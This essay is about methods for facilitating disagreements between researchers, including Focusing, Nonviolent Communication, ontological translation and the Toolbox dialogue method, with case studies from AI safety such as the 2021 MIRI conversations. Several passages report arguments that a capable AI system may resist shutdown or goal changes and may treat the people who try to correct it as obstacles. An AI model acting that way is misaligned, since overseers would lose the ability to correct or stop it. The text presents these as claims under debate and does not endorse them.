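Gendlin also used Focusing outside therapy, in a course on constructing theories. He asked students to work on things they knew about their subjects but couldn't yet say. One student realised he meant something "about which we have to do hemming and hawing". *Introduction to "Thinking at the Edge"* (Gendlin, 2004) gives the example of an experienced pilot who has an odd doubt about the weather although the forecast is clear. Most people wouldn't fly, even if the pilot couldn't explain the doubt. Gendlin admits that he chose a favourable example, because an experienced pilot has already taken the forecast into account, so the doubt must come from something else. Elbow's *Felt Sense and the Wrong Word* connects the felt sense with the philosopher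 Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell.

A facilitator can use this by slowing the conversation down. When Leo says that something about the proposal bothers him, she might ask him to wait for a word that fits. He tries "circular", decides it isn't right, and then says "inbred". Gendlin gently asks what the word would mean if it could mean exactly what the speaker means by it, rather than telling the speaker to define it. He says that people typically answer with three or four fresh, metaphorical sentences. In Gendlin's account, people can recognise the right words because the felt sense changes when the words come, and they prefer to stay stuck until then.

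*Thinking at the Edge (TAE) Steps* (Gendlin and Hendricks, 2004) turns this into written exercises. The writer puts the central point into one short sentence, even though the sentence doesn't really express it, and underlines the key word. They notice that the word's dictionary meaning is not what they mean, try a second and a third word, and reject those too. Then they write down what they wanted each word to mean.

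Next they collect real events that seem related, even if they can't say why. One example is a dentist who explains his politics while his thumb is in the patient's mouth. The writer draws a general pattern from this event, that speaking to someone who can't answer can be intrusive. Gendlin and Hendricks prefer real events to generalisations because an event contains details that the writer hasn't yet noticed. Leo might remember two reviewers with the same supervisor who missed the same error in a paper. In the online discussion *books literature on resolving technical disagreements*, somebody asked for concrete ways to put unstated premises into words, and another reader recommended this process.

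Gendlin's rules for the listener are stricter than Tyre's. The listener speaks only to say that they can't follow or to check that they have understood. They also write down the speaker's exact words and read them back on request. Gendlin warns that if the listener adds anything, the speaker almost always loses touch with the felt sense or has a narrower sense of it. By this standard, a facilitator who quickly offers Leo a neat summary and five hypothetical cases is interfering. It seems sensible to offer these only after he has looked for his own words and either found some or given up. Gendlin's teachers also interrupt people who say "mine is like yours", so Priya has to keep quiet while Leo does this, even if she only wants to say that she has felt the same thing.

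Leo may find it hard to form a felt sense. *Focusing-Oriented Experiential Psychotherapy* identifies three obstacles: intellectual speculation, being overwhelmed by emotion, and attacking oneself. Speculation seems the most likely obstacle for researchers. When a facilitator asks Leo what bothers him, he may produce a clever theory about what could bother a person in his position.

Gendlin claims that when someone experienced in a field senses something, there is always something there, though it may be quite different from what it seemed. Even if he is right, his claim can't settle a dispute between two experienced researchers with opposite intuitions. Putting an objection into words gives them both something to examine, but they still have to find out whether it is correct. Leo may also be satisfied with words that don't describe the real cause of his unease, if one mental process reaches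 conclusions and another justifies them.

The evidence for Focusing comes from therapy. *restoring the wholeness of being*, an article about treating trauma, reports that more than 50 studies have linked Focusing with successful outcomes in psychotherapy. Success there means that the client is better, which is little evidence of whether a researcher's objection is true. Some readers dislike Gendlin's claim that this knowledge is in the body. A facilitator can leave that question open and still give Leo time to reject the first two words he thinks of.

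### Nonviolent Communication and Convergent Facilitation

Nonviolent Communication (NVC) is the psychologist Marshall Rosenberg's method for expressing a complaint without an accusation. The speaker states separately what they observed, how they feel about it, what they need, and what they are asking for. Instead of "you never take my work seriously", Leo might say, "You haven't commented on the two drafts I sent. I'm frustrated, because I need to know whether to continue. Could you read one by Friday?"

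Tyre thinks NVC works because it makes people be specific, which he also considers the main strength of double crux. He says the two methods are distinct but share some sub-skills, and that NVC would be more useful for most everyday conflicts. In a research dispute, a facilitator can use it when an argument becomes personal. If Priya tells Leo that he is being reckless, the facilitator might ask whether she is worried that the group will publish something it can't take back. Leo can respond to that worry without first defending his character. But Leo could be considerate and still be wrong about the danger, so they eventually have to return to the evidence.

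Convergent Facilitation is a three-step method for groups, described in *Convergent Facilitation Materials*. The group first translates its members' conflicting views into deeper principles that everyone accepts, then uses those principles to develop new proposals, and finally works out a solution together. In the page's example, a group in Minnesota used the method to resolve a dispute over child custody, despite entrenched positions and personal mistrust. The page attributes the resolution to the method, as the only new factor, but it is promotional material, and a single case can't rule out other explanations.

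Tyre has explored Convergent Facilitation, but he hasn't said which parts of it he uses. The first step looks the most useful to a facilitator. For example, two partners who can't agree on whose design to build may both accept that they need a result before their grant runs out, which gives them a way to compare the designs. Convergent Facilitation may also help with larger groups, where Tyre expects double crux to fail. If three people disagree, he would have two of them look for a double crux first, and then one of those two do the same with the third. He doesn't think double crux can coordinate more than about six people.

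In *books literature on resolving technical disagreements*, Tyre called Convergent Facilitation and the other methods he listed tangential at best to what he wanted. It seemed to him that many people work on settling disputes but few do it to find the right answer. If Priya and Leo disagree about whether a model can hide its plans, they can't find out from a list of principles they both accept.

### Does it help to point out an inconsistency?

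A facilitator who tracks two people's arguments for several hours will sometimes notice that one of them has contradicted themselves. Tyre and a reader, Zack M. Davis, disagreed about what the facilitator should do then.

Tyre recommended that people ask each other for specific examples, but he worried that some would do this to catch the other person out. In his experience, people rarely change their minds when they feel trapped in an inconsistency, but often do when they feel that someone has understood what they are trying to defend and then gives them relevant evidence. So he generally prefers to help a person clarify and support their point, even when he suspects it is wrong.

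Davis replied that people who choose to use double crux presumably want to correct their mistakes, so exposing an inconsistency, if it is real, is a form of collaboration. He would want to hear about a flaw in his own thinking right away. He argued that trying to support an idea that contradicts itself wastes everyone's time. He also asked Tyre, who had said only that his rule holds in general, to specify the exceptions.

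Another reader thought it depends on how central the inconsistency is. People can more easily appreciate a contradiction in their main argument than one in a side remark. Some rules of thumb are useful even though they aren't meant to be consistent, so it helps if the facilitator can notice a contradiction and move on.

None of them offered data, and they were partly answering different questions. Davis described how he wants others to treat him, while Tyre described how people usually react. Both can be right, since a person may sincerely want to hear about their mistakes and still become defensive when told, especially if being inconsistent feels to them like being a bad researcher. They also partly agree, since Davis accepts that people should try to understand each other and that someone who looks for faults in an idea they don't understand will probably find only their own misunderstandings.

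The facilitator also has to be careful when she points out a contradiction in one person's argument, because it can look like taking the other's side. But if she says nothing, both people will be reasoning from a mistake. She can usually start with a question. Suppose Mara says there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody will build AI as capable as a human researcher by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe by then. Earlier, she seemed to say that only AI that capable could cause one. If so, the second probability can't be higher than the first.

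The facilitator could say, "I have you down as thinking that a catastrophe would need AI as capable as a researcher. Is that right?" Mara may answer that weaker systems could also help someone build a biological weapon, in which case her numbers are consistent and the facilitator's notes were wrong. If she says yes, the facilitator can read both numbers back to her and ask which one she wants to change.

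## How is an argument carried from one researcher's concepts into another's?

Paraphrasing sometimes fails however carefully people do it, because each person restates the other's claim in their own concepts and so changes it. Tyre's remedy, which he calls ontological translation, is to learn each person's conceptual vocabulary until it makes natural sense to him, and then carry models and arguments back and forth between the two people.

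### Translating one argument

Suppose Mara, a theorist, says that a highly capable AI system will have goals and will therefore resist being shut down. Leo, who trains language models, replies that models don't have goals. She thinks he is ignoring the danger, and he thinks she is imagining a little person inside the machine.

The facilitator first talks to Mara and Leo separately and asks each for examples of things that have goals and things that don't. Mara says a chess program has the goal of winning, because if you block its plan it finds another. She says a falling rock has no goal, because it doesn't look for another way down when something blocks it. The facilitator keeps trying new cases until she can predict Mara's answers. For example, she correctly guesses that Mara will say a thermostat barely qualifies. Leo instead says a system has a goal only if it contains a stable representation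 of what it is trying to achieve, which a researcher could in principle find and read. He isn't sure that the chess program qualifies.

So Mara uses "goal" to describe behaviour, while Leo uses it for part of a mechanism. The facilitator restates Mara's argument without the word: "If you block one route to a result, a capable system finds another. Shutting it down blocks every route, so it may find a way to avoid being shut down." Mara says that is her argument. Leo has seen models work around obstacles, so he now sees why she is worried. But he points out that the same model will pursue the opposite result just as persistently if someone asks for that an hour later.

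Leo normally makes this objection by saying that a model is a crowd of characters, which Mara has always taken as a loose metaphor. The facilitator instead tells her, "Leo thinks the result a system pursues depends on the prompt, so there may be no single result it would protect from one conversation to the next." Leo accepts this wording. Mara recognises it as a serious objection and starts to wonder whether training on longer tasks would make the result more stable.

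Mara and Leo both have to check each translation, because only she can tell whether it still expresses her argument and only he can tell whether it makes sense to him.

Dropping a word also helps to show whether a dispute is only about that word, a method the philosopher David Chalmers recommended in *Verbal Disputes* (2011). If two people find nothing left to disagree about once they stop using the word, their dispute was verbal. If they still disagree, as Mara and Leo do, their disagreement is substantive and they now have a better statement of it. Chalmers thought that some concepts, perhaps including "ought", may be too basic to restate in simpler terms, in which case the method would fail on disputes about them.

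### When the facilitator has to go between

Tyre usually has the participants paraphrase each other, but in harder cases he first understands each view himself and then acts as an intermediary. A facilitator should probably act as an intermediary when a paraphrase is no closer to the original view after several corrections.

If every argument passes through the facilitator, anything she misunderstands will mislead both researchers, and they may end up understanding her tidier version of the arguments instead of each other. She should let them talk directly as soon as they can use the new wording themselves.

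Sabien's essay on double crux includes a variant for three people without a permanent facilitator. Whoever is least active at any point tries to work out what the other two are saying, and where and why they are missing each other's points. Once that person has a rough translation, they offer it. This usually draws them into the conversation, and someone else becomes the translator.

The variant gives everyone practice, and nobody has to find a specialist. But the translator may have a stake in the dispute and give the side they favour the better wording. The least active person may also be quiet because they can't follow the discussion.

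### What counts as "strong AGI"?

Two teams with very different expectations about AI have published an example of a shared definition. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass humans. That month, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay in which they compared AI to electricity and predicted gradual change.

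The teams later wrote a joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years at a workshop and found none. They noted that people had caused a lot of confusion by using "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean different things. They used it to mean something like "humans in the cloud", systems that would learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and could do virtually everything humans do, but faster and more cheaply.

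Narayanan and Kapoor agree that things would not be normal at all if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Without the definition above, a reader might think they expect even machines like these to change society slowly. The AI 2027 team agree that AI is broadly a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, though they think it might stop being one somewhat earlier. The definition does not resolve several other disagreements between them.

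| Question | AI 2027 team | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI a normal technology before strong AGI? | Broadly yes | Yes |
| Would it be normal if strong AGI were in use within a decade? | No | No |
| Is strong AGI likely within a decade? | More likely than not | No |
| How would it come about? | Rapidly, once AI automates AI research | Only through feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
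| Could other controls make up for a failure of alignment? | For weaker systems, but not for increasingly superhuman ones | They would help to manage the effects |

The teams also still have different concepts of AGI. According to the joint essay in Asterisk, Narayanan and Kapoor consider any kind of AGI a joint property of a system and its environment. A master key is a rough analogy, since whether it opens every door in a building depends on the locks too. Someone who thinks of AGI as a property of the system can ask whether a newly trained model has it, but Narayanan and Kapoor would also want to know where the model will work. A model may have all the medical knowledge it needs to help run a hospital, but not yet know how that particular hospital works or have permission to act there.

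A facilitator could therefore drop the term again and ask how much a system can learn inside a company before it has to learn on the job. Both teams have arguments that bear on this question, but they use different vocabularies. Narayanan and Kapoor write about speed limits, and point out that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could expand each round of testing. The AI 2027 team reply in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attribute the difference to data efficiency (how much a learner gets out of each example) and see no reason why AI systems couldn't become much more efficient.

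Both ideas fit into one formula. The number of days a system needs to learn a job is the number of real-world trials it needs divided by the number people allow per day. A system that needs a million trials and gets 1,000 a day will take 1,000 days, or nearly three years. If better data efficiency reduces the requirement to 10,000 trials, it will take ten days. The AI 2027 team expect the number of trials needed to fall, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise what limits the number allowed per day.

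Narayanan and Kapoor might well reject this translation as incomplete. They also think organisations and laws have to change before people can make full use of AI, and those changes don't depend on how many trials a system needs. The facilitator would then have to add a separate term for this delay and check the formula with both teams again. The AI 2027 team could answer that the delay hardly applies inside AI companies, which face little regulation and are very good at using their own systems. The two sides would then disagree about how far an AI company can get before it depends on anyone else.

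### Seeing one worldview from inside another

In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say such exchanges are difficult because the parts of a worldview reinforce one another. These parts are assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, tools for reasoning, predictions and possibly values. Someone who takes one statement from another person's worldview and interprets it within their own may conclude that the other person is clueless.

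The AI 2027 team often ask Narayanan and Kapoor, who answer that it will look much like 2025, what the world will look like in 2027. The team then ask about 2035 or 2045, and see the lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think such scenarios make sense only within the AI 2027 team's worldview. In their own, people, institutions and politics can still bring about radically different futures, so a detailed forecast would overstate what anyone can know.

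The teams also disagree about what the cruxes are. For Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, one crux is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems that then make further improvements. He was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it. They gave it little space because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the systems, where better technical design can't remove them. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. A facilitator could start from this concession, because it means both sides would count the same event as evidence.

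The term "human ability" causes similar trouble. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, especially teams using simple automated tools. Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah had put no particular pressure on people to become the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor think human abilities come largely from tools, including AI, so they saw this as an answer to a claim they hadn't made. A facilitator could ask both sides whether an AI system will forecast elections much better than a trained team with simple automated tools. Alexander's point about evolution would then matter only if it showed a limit on what such a team can do.

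Removing an ambiguous word, such as "adoption", sometimes exposes a disagreement about data. To show that AI is spreading extremely fast, the AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between deployment, which gives people access to a technology, and diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. If the two sides agreed to stop saying "adoption", they would still have to find out why the 76 and 12 per cent figures are so different. The studies may have asked different questions or surveyed different doctors.

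Narayanan and Kapoor are a party to the dispute they describe, and almost anyone can dismiss a good objection by saying it comes from another worldview. The AI 2027 team also call the disagreement "paradigmatic", but they state it as a prediction that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. People with either worldview can understand that prediction and eventually check it.

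Narayanan and Kapoor prefer moderated conversations to exchanges of essays, and wrote in 2025 that they had taken part in eight to ten of these conversations over the previous year. They say that people understand each other more easily when they can reply at once, and are more willing to ask stupid questions when they know somebody will edit the conversation before publication.

### Do people need a common language?

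The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn described a more general version of this problem in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called rival scientific theories incommensurable when they lack a shared set of concepts and standards for comparing them. For example, followers of Ptolemy counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, while followers of Copernicus counted the Earth as a planet but not the Sun or Moon. To accept that the Earth is a planet, a Ptolemaic astronomer had to change what he meant by "planet" as well as accept a new fact.

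In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn wrote that people whose communication has broken down can recognise each other as members of different language communities and become translators. They can look for the terms that cause trouble and learn how the other side would describe a case. Tyre does something similar. Kuhn added that someone can translate a theory into their own language without coming to think in the theory's own language. Tyre draws a similar distinction between a view that seems reasonable and one that seems natural.

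Kuhn later argued that learning a language is different from translating it. A historian can learn what eighteenth-century chemists meant by "phlogiston", a substance they thought burning things gave off, even though modern chemistry has no equivalent term and the old terms depend on one another for their meaning. The philosopher Donald Davidson had objected that Kuhn himself explained the old theories in modern English, so their concepts couldn't be so alien. Kuhn replied that he had been teaching readers parts of the old language. If he was right, a facilitator may understand Mara's concepts and still find no short way to express her argument in Leo's. The facilitator would then do better to spend an hour teaching Leo how Mara uses her terms.

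Researchers can also work together without fully understanding each other. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the historian Peter Galison compared physics to a trading zone, where peoples with different customs agree on the terms of an exchange even though the goods mean different things to each. They may develop a simplified language, or pidgin, just for trading. During the Second World War, physicists and radio engineers in the United States developed shared ways of describing and calculating that let them build radar together.

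Galison also answered the claim that Newton's and Einstein's followers could not really compare their theories because they meant different things by "mass". In the early twentieth century, physicists with rival theories of the electron disagreed about what mass was, but they agreed that measuring how electric and magnetic fields deflect fast electrons would help decide between the theories. Similarly, the AI 2027 team can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on how to measure AI progress without agreeing on what AGI is. A facilitator who is short of time might aim for a shared test like this. But each side may still find the other's view absurd, and they may disagree about the next result that the test doesn't cover.

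### How much of the subject must a facilitator know?

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans define interactional expertise as the ability to talk about a field like an insider, which a person can have without being able to do the specialists' work. People acquire it by talking with specialists at length. Reading the papers isn't enough, because papers don't show which results insiders take seriously.

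After studying gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years, Collins tested whether he could pass as one. He and a physicist from the field each answered seven questions, and nine researchers tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. The test was much like Caplan's Ideological Turing Test, with judges who knew the field. It covered only one person and seven questions that needed no calculation, but it suggests that someone can understand specialists' concepts well without doing their research.

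A facilitator has to understand only the concepts on which the dispute depends, and the researchers who use them can correct her mistakes. She doesn't need to spend thirty years preparing or be able to pass as a physicist. If she still can't predict the researchers' answers to new questions after meeting each of them individually, she needs more preparation or a second facilitator who knows the subject.

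Some of what the facilitator needs doesn't come up in the individual meetings. She may have to think of a test case that neither researcher has mentioned, or notice that a neat restatement omits a condition specialists consider essential. An active researcher would find both easier, but would probably also have an opinion about the dispute. Someone who has listened to the field for several years without joining either side may therefore be the best choice. Tyre fits this description fairly well, since he has worked for years among the people whose conversations he facilitates.

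### The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative

A facilitator can rely less on subject knowledge if a questionnaire brings out the researchers' differences. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, a group of philosophers and scientists that grew out of a 2005 seminar at the University of Idaho, has used one since the 2000s with teams from several disciplines.

Hubbs, O'Rourke and Orzack (2021) write in *Responding to unacknowledged disciplinary differences with the Toolbox dialogue method* that collaborators often don't know how their views of research differ, and that anyone who notices may keep quiet to avoid seeming like a troublemaker. The Toolbox method addresses this with a workshop of three to four hours. Each person first rates statements such as "Scientific research must be hypothesis driven", which some scientists consider obvious, while others rarely use hypotheses. The team then discusses the ratings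 for 60 to 90 minutes, and afterwards does a joint exercise such as drawing a map of the project's concepts.

The organisers deliberately leave the terms undefined, whereas Sabien would have participants define theirs near the start. O'Rourke (2013), in *Structured Dialogue to Uncover Research Assumptions*, told participants that any vagueness or ambiguity was for them to negotiate. The ambiguity helps people discover that they use a word differently. Two colleagues may agree that "value-neutral scientific research is possible" and then find that one means research without political aims and the other means research in which nobody has to decide what is worth studying. The facilitator intervenes only lightly, and participants can start with any statement they like.

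By 2013, about 820 people had taken part in 109 workshops, and by 2021 more than 370 teams had done so, according to Hubbs and colleagues. Td-net, a Swiss network for research that crosses disciplines, considers the original questionnaire unsuitable for groups that include non-researchers, because its statements concern issues only researchers are familiar with.

In *How to talk to strangers*, Schnapp, Rotschy and colleagues (2012) report that 85 per cent of participants in science and engineering workshops said the workshop had made them more aware of their teammates' knowledge, opinions or scientific approach. O'Rourke puts the number of participants in these assessments at 139. The results are encouraging, but self-reports are weak evidence here because people who misunderstand each other often believe the conversation went well.

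Schnapp and colleagues also found that 35 per cent of answers to a version of the questionnaire for health researchers changed substantially between the start and end of the workshop. Some of those people may have changed their minds, and others may only have interpreted the statement differently. Some answers would probably change even if people filled in the questionnaire twice without talking, and we would need to know how many to tell how much the dialogue contributed.

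*Enhancing cross-disciplinary science through philosophical dialogue*, a study of 20 workshops, comes closer to measuring understanding. In data from some of the workshops, participants became more accurate at judging how similar their colleagues' philosophical views were. This is better evidence than a feeling of having understood, but people who have just heard their colleagues explain their ratings could improve without learning the reasons behind them. Participants also formed more opinions on the philosophical questions, some of which they had never considered, so a workshop may create some differences as well as reveal existing ones.

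Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley (2021), in *Improving philosophical dialogue interventions to better resolve problematic value pluralism*, draw on their experience with the Initiative to argue that dialogue is good at helping environmental scientists detect conflicting values but less good at helping them coordinate those values. For instance, two scientists may both value "sustainability", but one means having enough of a resource and the other means keeping a natural system working. Dialogue can reveal this difference, but the scientists may still want different things.

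In another example from Laursen and colleagues, two climate modellers disagree about the discount rate, which determines how much future costs count today. One cares most about people alive now and prefers 5 per cent, while the other gives more weight to future generations and prefers 1 per cent. A cost of $100 million in 20 years counts as about $38 million today for the first modeller (100/1.05²⁰) and $82 million for the second (100/1.01²⁰). Both understand what a discount rate is, and they could run the model with each rate. But Laursen and colleagues point out that the project's sponsor may require a single answer, and that one modeller may think it morally wrong to use the other's rate.

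## What happened when AI researchers tried it?

Tyre keeps nearly all of his conversations confidential, so only a few cases are public. For most of these, the evidence is a short account by someone who took part or heard about it from others.

### Drexler and Garrabrant

Eric Drexler and Scott Garrabrant talked for three days some time before April 2019. Garrabrant worked at MIRI on the theory of agents, while Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, with no need for a single agent pursuing its own goals. In the Long-Term Future Fund's grant report, Habryka first wrote that Tyre had facilitated the conversation, but Tyre pointed out that he had done so with Eliana Lorch, Anna Salamon and Owen Cotton-Barratt.

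If all four facilitators stayed throughout, six people each spent three days on a disagreement between two of them, a total of 18 working days. Tyre says both Drexler and Garrabrant found his help useful. Neither Tyre nor Habryka says what the two men came to understand, or whether either changed his plans afterwards. Because there were four facilitators, it is also hard to know what any one of them contributed.

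### A success that did not repeat

Garrabrant has described taking part in a "fishbowl" double crux, in which two people talk while the others watch, on the second-to-last day of a workshop. It went so well that the group gave up most of the last day's programme to continue. The last day went so well that people cancelled their flights and extended the workshop.

He doesn't name the other speaker. The last two days and an extension would come to about three days, so this may be the conversation with Drexler, in which case the two accounts describe the same success.

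When the organisers of another workshop later asked Garrabrant to give a talk, he told them talks were boring and suggested replacing several with fishbowl double cruxes. They tried it, but he doesn't think much of value came out of any of the conversations. He thinks the main reason was that Tyre wasn't there, and the second was regression to the mean. People try to repeat things that went exceptionally well, but luck usually helped the first time, so the repeat tends to be more ordinary.

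Luck could explain more of the difference than Garrabrant allows. Tyre estimates that he makes a dramatic difference in about one conversation in ten. At that rate, if he had facilitated three conversations at the second workshop, there would have been a 73 per cent chance (0.9³) that he made no dramatic difference in any of them. The workshops probably differed in other ways too. Two people at the first had found something they badly wanted to keep talking about, whereas people at the second were filling slots in a programme.

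### Habryka and Shlegeris on AI takeoff

On 23 August 2020, Habryka and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, held an online double crux about whether AI takeoff, the transition to extremely powerful AI, will be slow or fast. According to the announcement, *Double Crux with Buck Shlegeris and Oliver Habryka* (2020), Tyre would facilitate the discussion for one and a half to two hours, and then the audience would ask questions. The two planned to try to communicate with each other rather than present a case to the audience.

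Somebody later asked Tyre how good the facilitation had been compared with his other conversations. He put the value he had added in the bottom 5 per cent, because he had done very little and thought the conversation would have gone much the same without him. He rated the little he did somewhat higher, at around the 15th to 20th percentile. He said an active facilitator can help much more than one who mostly stays in the background, but can also annoy people and disrupt the conversation more.

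He had little room to do better, because the session lasted only two hours, at most half of what he likes to set aside for a real disagreement, and an audience was listening. It was also a rare chance for outsiders to watch him work. One reader, who had read and heard a lot about double crux but had never seen it done, asked repeatedly for a transcript. The organisers replied that they would probably make one.

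### What Tyre and his participants report

Tyre thinks the median result of his help is "eh, that was moderately helpful", mostly because a third person frees up the participants' working memory. He thinks he has helped dramatically in perhaps one conversation in ten. Those conversations weren't working at all until he joined, and then the participants had several breakthroughs in understanding. He warned that this impression might be biased. He had begun asking participants after each conversation how much difference he had made, and hoped to have much better numbers within a few months.

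The same pattern explains an odd remark Tyre made about Habryka and Shlegeris. He called their conversation a median outcome but also put it at about the 30th percentile, adding that he might be confused about percentiles. The median is always the 50th percentile, but a typical result can be far below the average when a few results are very good. If nine conversations in ten are worth 1 unit and the tenth is worth 20, the median is 1 and the mean is 2.9. Someone who asks Tyre for help should therefore expect a modest result, even if the practice as a whole is well worth the time.

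When Tyre made his offer public, he included testimonials from five people. He had asked several past participants for short, honest comments and included every one he received. But he acknowledged that he had mostly asked people he expected to be positive.

Of the five, Hubinger said that his hard conversations would have been "essentially impossible without good facilitation", and Habryka said that most of his would have been difficult to hold without Tyre. Habryka thought much of the value came simply from having someone who was willing to facilitate and whom people knew to be reasonable. He called Tyre "pretty decent" at the work and couldn't think of anyone substantially more skilled. He also found Tyre hard to review, because people have no shared standard for what a facilitator should do.

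Tyre's own estimate covers how conversations go once they start, so it may leave out part of his value. But if much of that value comes from his reputation, another trusted person might provide it without knowing 50 sub-skills.

Salamon reports in her testimonial that Tyre can often help when most people would assume a conversation is stuck, for instance because it comes down to a difference in aesthetics or in basic ideas about knowledge. Mathew Fallshaw recalls a complicated discussion with a collaborator in 2017 that was going badly and improved markedly once Tyre joined. But people tend to ask for help when a discussion is at its worst, and some of those discussions would have improved anyway. None of the five mentions a belief that anyone gave up.

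### The 2021 MIRI conversations

Between September and November 2021, MIRI held a long series of written conversations on Discord about advanced AI. Yudkowsky talked with Ngo, Christiano, Shulman and several others, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited. Outsiders can understand the disagreement much better from these logs than from the testimonials, because they can follow it line by line.

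Ngo and Yudkowsky began their conversations on 5 September. Yudkowsky said that he thought alignment was extremely difficult, that some people disagreed, and that he hoped they could fully resolve the question that day. Their last listed conversation was on 4 October.

Ngo soon suggested that AI systems might make progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky replied that a system able to do this would already be extremely dangerous. Ngo said this seemed to be a crux for him. He then proposed that a system could understand the world much better than people do while being much less "agentic", meaning less inclined to pursue goals. He asked whether that was a crux for Yudkowsky.

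Yudkowsky answered that nobody can train a system to drive red cars very well without also making it able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. He thought that solving hard intellectual problems and pursuing goals in the world overlap in a similar way. Ngo pointed to GPT-3, an early language model that could do some reasoning without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 worked by combining a huge number of shallow, memorised patterns, and that Ngo would expect less separation between the two abilities if he knew what proving theorems requires.

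Yudkowsky and Ngo narrowed the disagreement. Yudkowsky accepted that a system built on shallow patterns might prove a theorem just beyond human reach without learning to reason deeply, but he denied that this was much like solving alignment. Ngo then suggested that they look at what science and taking over the world have in common. Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining the connection to anyone.

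A facilitator might have helped most at this point. Yudkowsky believed that Ngo would agree if he understood a certain theory, but couldn't get it across, so Ngo couldn't assess it. A facilitator could have listed a dozen tasks, from proving a theorem to designing a car, and asked Yudkowsky which ones need the deeper kind of reasoning. Ngo could then have tried to predict the answers. If he succeeded, he would have learnt something about the theory even though Yudkowsky couldn't state it.

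Soares, the moderator, restated some of the participants' arguments. He compared a powerful AI system's plan to a laser that has to hit a distant target, even if the beam must be refocused in fog or redirected around mirrors. In this analogy, people who try to shut the system down are like fog, and people who try to change its goal are like mirrors. So anyone who wants a system that is both powerful and easy to correct is asking for a beam that overcomes every obstacle except the ones people put there. In a later conversation, Soares also tried to sharpen what he took to be Ngo's criticism of Yudkowsky. Restating both sides' views is part of a facilitator's job, though Soares was restating his own colleague's view in the first case and an opponent's in the second.

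Two months later, Yudkowsky added notes about what had gone wrong. He had arrived with guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions, so Yudkowsky sometimes seemed to be avoiding the questions when he was working toward an answer indirectly. He thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions, or if he had only answered what Ngo asked. A facilitator who had met each of them beforehand might have noticed the mismatch.

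He also asked readers not to summarise him with phrases such as "Eliezer's main idea is", and preferred "Eliezer replied that". He chose his arguments to suit whoever he was talking to, so the point he stressed with Ngo was not necessarily the one his own view depended on. This is a problem for any facilitator who distils a long explanation into one statement. The speaker may accept the statement even if it is only their answer to this particular listener, which is one more reason to ask whether it is a crux.

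According to MIRI's summary, by 4 October they were discussing "shallow cognition" and "deep generality", which is close to where they had started. The conversations with Christiano, about whether AI will advance gradually or suddenly, continued until late November, ending with predictions for the near future and the evolution of human intelligence. In *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, a discussion held afterwards, one participant attributed the trouble to moderate differences in how he and Yudkowsky think about the future and large differences in how they communicate. If that is right, a third person who could translate between their communication styles might have helped more than further argument.

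### Is it worth the time?

Soares moderated even though he no longer expected such efforts to bring people together. He has said that since about 2017 he has thought that trying to resolve old, entrenched disagreements with particular people in the field is a poor use of time.

Soares bases his argument mainly on Christiano, whom he considers one of the field's most impressive researchers and who has spent a lot of time trying to understand MIRI's views. Soares spent something like 100 hours on their disagreements without the two converging much, so he sees little hope in spending an extra hour on someone who knows MIRI's thinking less well. He had already spent about 40 hours (possibly more than 100) on his disagreements with Daniel Dewey, 30 on those with Nick Beckstead, 20 on those with Holden Karnofsky and 15 on those with Tom Davidson. He thinks Christiano should reason the same way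 and see Soares as oddly fixed in his opinions and therefore not very productive to talk to.

Soares still sees a use for arguments. People regularly tell him that he has convinced them of some claim about AI, but their views were rarely as far from his as Christiano's, and he can't recall convincing anyone that distant on purpose. So he recommends that researchers write down what they believe, get on with their own work, and occasionally argue with opponents to find the weak points in their own case. He accepts that such conversations can cause small changes of mind, which may add up. He makes an exception for research that damages the field's common interests. That exception seems to apply to one of Tyre's cases, in which a man thinks his colleague's project does more harm than good.

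Several people questioned whether Soares had given the methods a fair trial. One asked how many of the hours with Christiano had used the double crux procedure or involved CFAR's staff. Soares listed "facilitated discussion" among the methods he tried, along with plain argument, slow written exchanges and live written debate, but he didn't say who facilitated it or how long it lasted. So his experience may be weak evidence of what a trained facilitator could do. The same commenter asked whether he had planned breaks of several days, in which either person could change his mind in private. The commenter also suggested a kind of insurance for whoever turned out to be wrong, such as a promise from the winner never to dismantle the loser's faction.

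A rough calculation shows how far Soares's experience is from Tyre's. If half of Soares's 205 hours were conversation, he had time for about 25 four-hour sessions. If each session had a one in ten chance of a dramatic improvement, the chance of seeing none would be about 7 per cent (0.9²⁵). Tyre may have had easier disagreements, or his facilitation may have made the difference. They may also have been counting different things, with Tyre counting breakthroughs in understanding and Soares counting convergence.

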